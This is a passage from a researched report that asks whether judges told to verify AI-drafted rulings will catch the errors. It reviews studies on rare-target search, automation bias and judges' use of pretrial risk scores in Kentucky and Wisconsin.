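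People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before they call an item a target and how long they look before deciding there is none.

Slips of the hand may be a third source of misses. People who had the correction key missed only 10% of the rarest tools, and Fleck and Mitroff inferred that many misses happened because people had already pressed "absent" by the time they noticed the tool. They doubted that rarity would cause many misses in radiology, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in the experiment took less than three seconds per picture. By the same reasoning, a judge who can reread a draft before signing it should miss few errors because of their rarity.

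But a later study found the effect among radiologists. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the usual work of 14 specialists over nine months. Cancers still made up about 1% of what the specialists saw, and they missed 30% of the added ones. Six of the specialists later read all 100 images in a single session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were obvious enough for all six to find.

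Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced misses there. Their experiment is the closest of these to an adjudicator's situation, because experts did their normal work with no fixed time limit on each image.

The rarity of each kind of target also seems to have its own effect. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

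### What reduces the effect

Telling people to try harder seems to do little. Fleck and Mitroff warned participants against answering "absent" out of habit, yet those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people have little voluntary control over this behavior even when they know the search is important. The immigration courts' memo telling adjudicators to be "vigilant" may therefore have little effect.

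Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection of rare targets. That change used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

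Courts could apply a similar idea by planting known errors among real drafts, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted targets mainly helped people find more of the same kind. Motivation may also help. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers reduced misses by increasing people's interest in the task, and also by misinforming them about their performance, which a court could hardly do to its judges.

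### What happens as drafts improve

If people who review text behave like people who search images, they will miss a larger share of errors as AI tools improve and errors become rarer. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even when reviewers are careful.

Suppose a tool makes an error in 10% of drafts, and the reviewer notices something odd in 80% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, 800 faulty ones and 450 sound ones will look odd. A reviewer who investigates all 1,250 will find an error in 64% of them.

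The court then buys a tool that makes an error in only 1% of drafts. Now 80 faulty drafts look odd, along with 495 sound ones, so about six investigations in seven find nothing. After enough of those, a busy reviewer starts to approve mildly odd drafts without checking them. Suppose this lowers the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

| Per 10,000 drafts | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 1,000 | 100 |
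| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 800 | 60 |
| Errors that escape | 200 | 40 |

The new tool makes one-tenth as many errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls only to one-fifth, from 200 to 40. The parties are still much better off with the new tool. This would be true even if the reviewer stopped checking, because 100 errors would then go uncaught, compared with 200 under the old tool.

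At five minutes per draft, review takes about 833 hours with either tool, but the time spent for each error caught rises from roughly one hour with the old tool to 14 hours with the new one. A court manager who saw those figures might well cut the time allowed for review, as the reviewers in Lijo's model cut their own.

Some kinds of AI error are already rare. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues of clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. They found invented content in 2 of 100 summaries, which made it as rare as the rarest tools in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. They found omissions in 25, so the low-prevalence effect is less of a concern for omissions.

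### Does any of this apply to reading?

A draft ruling remains available until the judge has finished with it, whereas Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly contrasts vigilance experiments, which use fleeting signals, with medical screening, in which the image remains until the expert moves on. The vigilance decrement is therefore a weak guide to how people check documents. The low-prevalence effect is a better guide because it appears when people can look for as long as they like. Expertise is unlikely to protect a judge, because Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

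The effect may be weaker in court than in the laboratory because of differences in feedback. In many experiments, people are told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, they are mostly told that they were right to say "nothing there", which makes them more willing to say it again. Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was larger in studies that gave such feedback. In two of the applied tasks they review, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without feedback.

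A judge seldom learns that an error got through or that a clean draft was in fact clean. In some classification experiments without feedback, people widened their idea of what counted as a target as targets became scarce. A judge who did this would start to query harmless wording, which takes time but lets fewer errors through. But Fleck and Mitroff also gave their participants no feedback and found a strong effect, so a lack of feedback doesn't guarantee that a judge will miss fewer errors.

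Most direct evidence on whether people notice errors in AI text comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates' summary of the study, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

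*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automated checking of medical notes, reports that Biro's physicians were about equally bad at catching omissions and false statements. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. If judges are similar, a judge who reads the draft eviction ruling with the case file open has at best about an even chance of noticing that the tenant's hospital letter is missing.

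Reviewers can do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common there, so the result fits the low-prevalence research. But dictation software also tends to produce words that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than a plausible false statement. No study here varied the frequency of errors in legal drafts, so the claim that judges will miss a larger share of errors as tools improve is still a prediction.

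People also miss errors for reasons other than inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent, software that carries out a task in several steps, as it worked on programming problems. Its output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly wrong, and sometimes defective in a way that was not apparent. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A break or fewer cases would not have helped them much, because they did not know what to test for or how to interpret what they found.

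## Do people who are told to check a machine's answer follow it anyway?

A reviewer can approve a machine's wrong answer even when evidence of the error is within reach. Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors and omission errors. The judge in the eviction case would make a commission error by acting on wrong advice, such as by signing a draft that gives the wrong date for the delivery of the court papers. It would be an omission error if the judge never looked for the missing hospital letter because nothing flagged it.

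Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it from people who look at that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A judge who never opened the file needs time or a reason to open it, but neither would help a judge who saw the right date in the file and assumed the software was right instead.

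Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that people can't avoid because their workload is unreasonable. By their definition, a judge with 159 cases in a day who signs drafts unread isn't showing automation bias, because even a skeptical judge wouldn't have time to check them properly. In most of the experiments below, people did have time to check.

### An instruction to verify

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the map or a gauge called for a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when a response was needed and recommended one. The experimenters told this half that the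 aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students without the aid missed 3% of the unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%, according to Aviation Today (2000). Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

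The students who used the aid followed it even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events and gave correct instructions at the same rate, but they put both figures at about 82%, so blind faith does not explain the results well. They also did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid. Based on total errors alone, an employer would have been right to install it, even though it caused mistakes that hardly anyone made without it.

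Skitka's second experiment tested something close to a duty to verify. All 144 students had the aid, worked alone or in pairs, and received one of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions about the aid | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check what it tells you | 3.84 |
| You must check what it tells you | 3.31 |
| You must check, plus training on the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

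The difference between "can" and "must" was small enough to be chance. Each group had only about 32 individuals or pairs, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that an order to verify is not enough to make people do it. Adding "Verify" to every message from the aid made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Training students about automation bias helped, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

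Professional pilots in a simulator modeled on a Boeing 747 behaved much like the students, even though the students had a joystick to manage and only course credit at stake. Researchers reminded the pilots that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire, then showed them a false fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. They knew the rule about checking but had not applied it. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, Aviation Today reports.

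### Judging a defendant before or after the machine

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used a task much closer to adjudication. The researchers asked 150 people from Spain to judge defendants in three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all pointed toward innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

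Half of the participants saw the AI's rating first and either confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgment first. Everyone chose between a high, medium and low probability of guilt. These are the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong:

| Share who judged the case correctly | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
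| Own judgment, AI rating not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who answered before seeing the wrong rating were nearly twice as likely to be right as people who had already seen it. Once they saw it too, they lost most of that advantage. 43% were then right, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Committing to a correct answer a minute earlier did not prevent the drop.

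With the machine's rating on screen, only 25 of the 150 people agreed with it. Another 58 gave the correct answer, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The wrong rating seems to have caused many of the errors by making people unsure about a case in which all the evidence pointed one way. A court that measured automation bias by counting how often judges agree with the software would miss this effect.

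In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged guilt on a scale from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which came with a wrong rating. When the evidence in those three cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had already seen it put it at 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the first group averaged 80 and the second 71. But the order again made no difference once both groups could see the rating. Only about 30% of each group then got all three cases with a wrong rating right.

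Other researchers have had better results from asking people to judge first. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen, whose participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then made another were the most accurate. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, people who decided before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often when it was wrong.

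Together, these experiments give a court some reason to have judges note a tentative ruling before they open an AI draft. The note would be most useful if somebody compared it with the final ruling, because the first judgment may be the better one. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which the AI gives a second opinion after the person has decided, and a human auditor or committee examines any disagreement.

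The participants in these experiments were nearly all laypeople, and the AI gave them a one-word rating that was wrong a third of the time. A judge gets several pages of reasoning from a tool that is probably right more often. The experiments don't show whether fluent reasoning would make an error more persuasive or give the judge more chances to notice it.

### Harsh mistakes and lenient ones

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested professionals on a familiar part of their job. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the grade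 to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

Finding the mistake took almost no effort because a list beside the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair grade.

| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
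| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining unfairness 22% larger in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as subject and county. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the study could have missed an effect of similar size.

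The label mattered less than the presence of a wrong grade. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points away from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original three-point error. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some of that distance may come from teachers' own views about what the work deserved. Still, the result suggests that a judge reviewing a clerk's draft has much the same difficulty as one reviewing a machine's.

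The label may have mattered only for harsh grades because the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. Their later answers to questions about the grader suggest this, and their ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

In court, the nearest equivalent to a harsh grade is a draft that wrongly denies a claim. If the teachers' pattern carries over, a judge would be less likely to correct that denial when software wrote it than when a clerk did. But the teachers left more of the error in place when a grade was too lenient, however it was labeled, so wrongful denials wouldn't necessarily survive review more often than wrongful grants.

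Experience did not change the effect of the label among these teachers. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology seemed more inclined to let a harsh AI grade stand, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Results for other professions conflict. Experienced pathologists relied less on AI in a study described below, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots missed more unannounced problems than inexperienced ones. A court therefore can't assume that experience will keep its senior judges from relying too much on AI.

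### Less time to decide

The teachers had no deadline. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested whether a deadline makes people defer more. They asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with a real AI system's estimate beside each image. For half of the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds.

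The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of DNA test requires at least that share of tumor cells. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, a person who had been right the first time switched to the AI's wrong answer. The researchers classified these cases as automation bias, a rate of 7%. Nineteen occurred under the time limit and 19 without it.

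Time pressure did seem to make the errors larger. Those 38 estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the time limit and 28 with it. There are too few estimates for a statistical test, so this only describes what happened.

A broader measure supports the idea that people lean more on a machine when they are rushed. Rosbach and colleagues calculated reliance on the AI as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

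where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. A person who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 40% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it, a difference unlikely to be chance.

The 7% figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. People estimating cells by eye will sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

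The AI also corrected 29 wrong judgments. On average it brought estimates closer to the truth, but slightly more of the switches across the 25% line went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Adjudicators also have to decide whether a case falls above or below a line, so a tool could improve their average estimate of how disabled a claimant is, for example, and still produce more wrong decisions.

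Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analyzed the same experiment further and found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. But they note that moving halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice is generally reasonable, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the pathologists relied on the AI about the right amount on average, but in the wrong cases.

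### Is following the machine a bias at all?

Collins (2025) takes this objection further in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, which examines an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. They gave online workers 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a class. An AI system offered its own predictions, and the researchers had reversed eight of the 36. Workers with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers with less time. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

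Collins points out that the researchers told the workers the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but it was 58% accurate in the main test. It was reasonable for the workers to believe the researchers and to follow an adviser who is right 85% of the time. We can also learn little from disagreement about what people were thinking. They might have started from the AI's answer and adjusted it, or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Collins adds that the effect of time was barely significant and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

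In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues varied how much time workers had and what they knew about the AI's confidence. Collins observes that every condition that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The objection is strong against that study but weaker against some of the others. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so they had no reason to prefer the aid when the two conflicted. Goulas's teachers could see which answers were correct. In both experiments, people had better evidence than the machine's answer but did not make full use of it. Skitka's students did, however, have to take their attention off the joystick to check, and a busy judge faces a similar trade-off.

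### Experts who trust the machine too little

Collins thinks people more often give good advice too little weight, and there is strong evidence for this among doctors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's disease probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The researchers compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

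The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists did move their estimates toward the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly canceled out.

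Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also found that the radiologists treated the two as independent, though both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and suspects pneumonia, and the AI gives a probability of 60% based on the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the prediction as separate confirmation, they count the same evidence twice.

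In their model, the first mistake alone wastes some of the AI's value, but the advice still helps. Only the double counting can make people less accurate with the AI than without it. Judges could easily double count too. A judge who reads an AI summary of a case file and then an AI draft of the ruling may be reassured when the two agree, but if the summary left out the hospital letter, the draft will probably leave it out too.

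The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. A duty to verify commits courts to the third arrangement, a person assisted by AI. In an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Collins cites, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks.

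People can trust a machine too little and still not check it carefully. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They attribute the low weight partly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. A judge could likewise insist on making the final decision and still read less of the file because a draft seemed confident.

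Racial prejudice may also affect when people trust a machine. In another experiment by Green and Chen, summarized by Agudo and colleagues, people estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend. They were more likely to follow the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. An average rate of following the advice would have hidden this pattern. A reviewer who shares this prejudice offers little protection to a defendant whom the software wrongly rates as dangerous.

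### Do warnings help?

If people follow wrong advice partly because they forget that machines make mistakes, a reminder is an easy remedy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments on an imaginary disease. Participants decided whether a patient was ill by judging whether a picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. An invented AI system labeled each picture. Its labels were always wrong when the cells were split 60% to 40% between the two colors, and right otherwise.

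In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. While they had the AI's help, they misclassified the misleading pictures at these rates:

| What they read about the AI | Errors on the misleading pictures |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
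| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

The first two descriptions contain the same information, but only the one that mentioned errors produced a statistically clear improvement over giving no information, and only in the later part of the AI-assisted task. The students who read nothing about accuracy afterwards estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true rate of about 17%. Like Skitka's students, they had noticed that the machine made mistakes but still followed its wrong answers.

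A general warning also reduced errors. In the second experiment, 198 people read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the misleading pictures while using the AI, compared with about 30% for the others.

The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI. Warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than this group. The warning reduced the harm but did not make the AI worth using for this task, which people could do almost perfectly on their own.

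These results are more encouraging than Skitka's, probably because checking was so easy. Anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see which color was more common, so a little extra suspicion was enough to get the right answer. For the same reason, the warnings did not lead people to reject good advice. A judge who doubts an AI draft still has to find and read the case it cites. Similarly, some courts attach short warnings to risk scores, but a judge who doubts a score still does not know what the right one would be.

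Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, thinks warnings are not enough. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says people need to learn "specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". The team is developing such training for teachers but has not yet reported whether it works. Skitka's results give this approach some support, since training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, while an order to verify did not.

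### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A duty to verify works only if reviewers reject wrong output and accept right output. A general change in trust tends to make people accept more of both or less of both, as Collins noticed in the study of online workers. Getting reviewers to trust machines less, as the pilots' experience might suggest, or more, as the radiologists' might, would therefore do little to make the duty work.

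Sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure from the search experiments, makes the difference clear. Here it measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty drafts from sound ones. The following numbers are invented and assume 10,000 drafts, of which 1,000 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty drafts questioned | Sound drafts questioned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 400 | 450 | 1.4 |
| More suspicious | 700 | about 1,740 | 1.4 |
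| Better at telling them apart | 700 | 450 | 2.2 |

The second reviewer catches 300 more faulty drafts than the first but also questions about 1,290 more sound ones. At five minutes each, those false alarms take more than 107 hours. A court with spare capacity might spend that time to prevent 300 wrong decisions. In a court with a heavy caseload, the reviewer will probably gradually go back to trusting the drafts. The third reviewer catches as many faulty drafts as the second without the extra false alarms.

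An instruction to be vigilant can at best turn the first reviewer into the second. To become the third, a reviewer needs information that isn't in the draft, such as what the judge learned from the hearing or the file before opening the draft. It would also help to know which mistakes a tool tends to make. If a court knew that its software usually gets dates right but often misstates what appeal courts held, its judges could use their few minutes to check the holdings. New York already requires judges and staff to be trained before they use AI. That training could cover the mistakes its approved tools make, but New York would first have to find out what they are.

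## What did judges and caseworkers do with risk scores?

In most experiments on automation bias, nobody's liberty depended on the answer, but studies of risk scores examine decisions in real cases. A risk score is a statistical estimate, shown to a decision-maker, of how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or come to harm. Kentucky has used these scores before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional central bank whose economist Alex Albright has studied the state's judges. Research on risk scores is the longest record of working judges deciding large numbers of real cases quickly with a machine's advice.

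### A few minutes on the phone

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial and on what terms. The judge may set money bail, a sum the person must deposit to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how this worked in Kentucky in the early 2010s. A court officer interviewed the person in jail, went through a list of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, and added up the points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival in jail and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

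Scores of this kind are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites an analysis of six pretrial tools. The tools ranked a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or be arrested again as riskier than a randomly chosen one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time. Chance would give 50%. A judge therefore has good reason to depart from a score fairly often, and a departure doesn't prove that the judge caught an error.

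In the vast majority of places that use pretrial risk scores, courts treat them as advice, and judges are free to depart from them (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*).

### One judge, with and without the score

The first randomized field trial of such a score, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. At a person's first hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature, with no deposit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part and saw the score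 only in even-numbered cases.

Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) used a slightly updated set of 1,891 cases to test whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature who then committed a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second kind is hard to count because nobody can observe what a person would have done under a decision the judge didn't make.

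Random assignment solves part of this problem. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature. Say it is 750 in every 1,000. If the judge releases 600 of them without the score and 620 with it, then unnecessary bail must have fallen from 150 people to 130. The researchers don't know the 750, but they don't need it, because

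U₁ − U₀ = S₀ − S₁

where U is the number of people who received unnecessary bail, S is the number released on a signature who committed no new crime, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the score. Everything on the right-hand side is observable.

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the judge must have agreed with it roughly two-thirds of the time even when it was hidden. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so a court that found its judges agreeing with software in 70% of cases could mistake that agreement for deference.

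The score did not significantly change the overall share of wrong decisions or the share of either kind of mistake, and the estimates were fairly precise. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear signs that the judge overrode the recommendation in the right cases. They calculated that the best policy would show the score only for people with many risk factors, and that this would reduce wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

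Always following the tool's recommendation would have required unnecessary bail from more people, because the tool was harsher than the judge. The judge protected defendants from that harshness mainly by having an independent view of the case, since the judge was about as accurate without the score as with it.

These results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method ahead of the final analysis. Raji and Liu also point out that a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. If so, the trial understates the effect scores would have in a court where every case came with one. The trial also had only one judge, so it can't show how much judges differ.

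### How a change in Kentucky faded

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law made the risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. It also recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which covered about 90% of the cases Albright studied. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason over the phone, even one as short as "flight risk."

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by law professor Megan Stevenson, examined more than one million criminal cases. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

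The number of people released from jail changed much less. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled the recommended default about two-thirds of the time.

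Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased with the releases, so some judges may have had sound reasons for returning to their old habits. Even so, compliance with a duty to verify could fade in the same way. A court that measured how carefully judges checked AI drafts in the first few months after a new rule could easily overestimate how carefully they would check three years later.

Requiring judges to give a reason did little to hold them to the recommendation. Similarly, if a court asked judges to certify that they had verified each draft but accepted a few standard words, the certificate would be little evidence that the judges had checked.

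### Cover from blame

After the recommendation was added in June 2011, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, from 31%. Albright asked why the recommendation had any effect, since it gave judges little new information. They could already ask for the risk level, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the judges who had previously ignored the risk level, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

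Release without money bail rose by about 15 points for people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. This happened even though any judge could see that they were low risk, so the score added almost no new information.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges cover. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct) × B > P(detention) × D

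where P(misconduct) is the chance that the person misbehaves if released without money bail, B is the blame the judge would then face, P(detention) is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and D is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose the two chances are 20% and 30%, B is 10 and D is 5. The left side is 2 and the right side 1.5, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and B falls to 6, the left side drops to 1.2 and the judge releases the same person.

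Albright's evidence is consistent with this account but does not measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy. If Albright is right, a court-approved AI tool could have a similar effect on a judge who signs its drafts. An error would seem partly the court administration's fault, so the judge would have less reason to look for it. A personal duty to verify works against this effect because it keeps the blame with the signer.

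More blame does not necessarily lead to better decisions, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Public scrutiny just before an election made judges who were running again much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they went back to normal, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

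Judges may also worry that relying on a score could hurt their standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, points out that scores can misrepresent risk, which undermines the legitimacy of both the score and the judge who relies on it. A judge with this worry has a reason to rely less on scores, even when they are sound.

### Unequal overrides

The Kentucky recommendation was identical for everyone with the same score, but judges did not apply it equally. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated its effect separately for white and Black defendants:

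| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Increase due to the recommendation, in percentage points | 17.5 | 9.4 |

If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be given money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

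Most of the racial difference arose between judges. Judges with more Black defendants on their lists responded less to the recommendation, with a response 4.1 points smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants. Once Albright allowed for each judge's own response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had similarly found no remaining effect on racial disparities after allowing for different trends in different courts. The 2025 version of Albright's paper has no section on race, so the evidence on race is less settled than the evidence on the overall effect.

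In Virginia, judges see risk scores at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences. The scores' influence also declined over time.

A duty to verify leaves each judge to decide how far to trust a draft and how much of it to check. Kentucky's experience suggests that this discretion can produce large differences between courtrooms, even when the rule and the software are the same. Two tenants with equally faulty draft rulings could get very different protection from errors, depending on which judge signs them.

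### Are the overrides any good?

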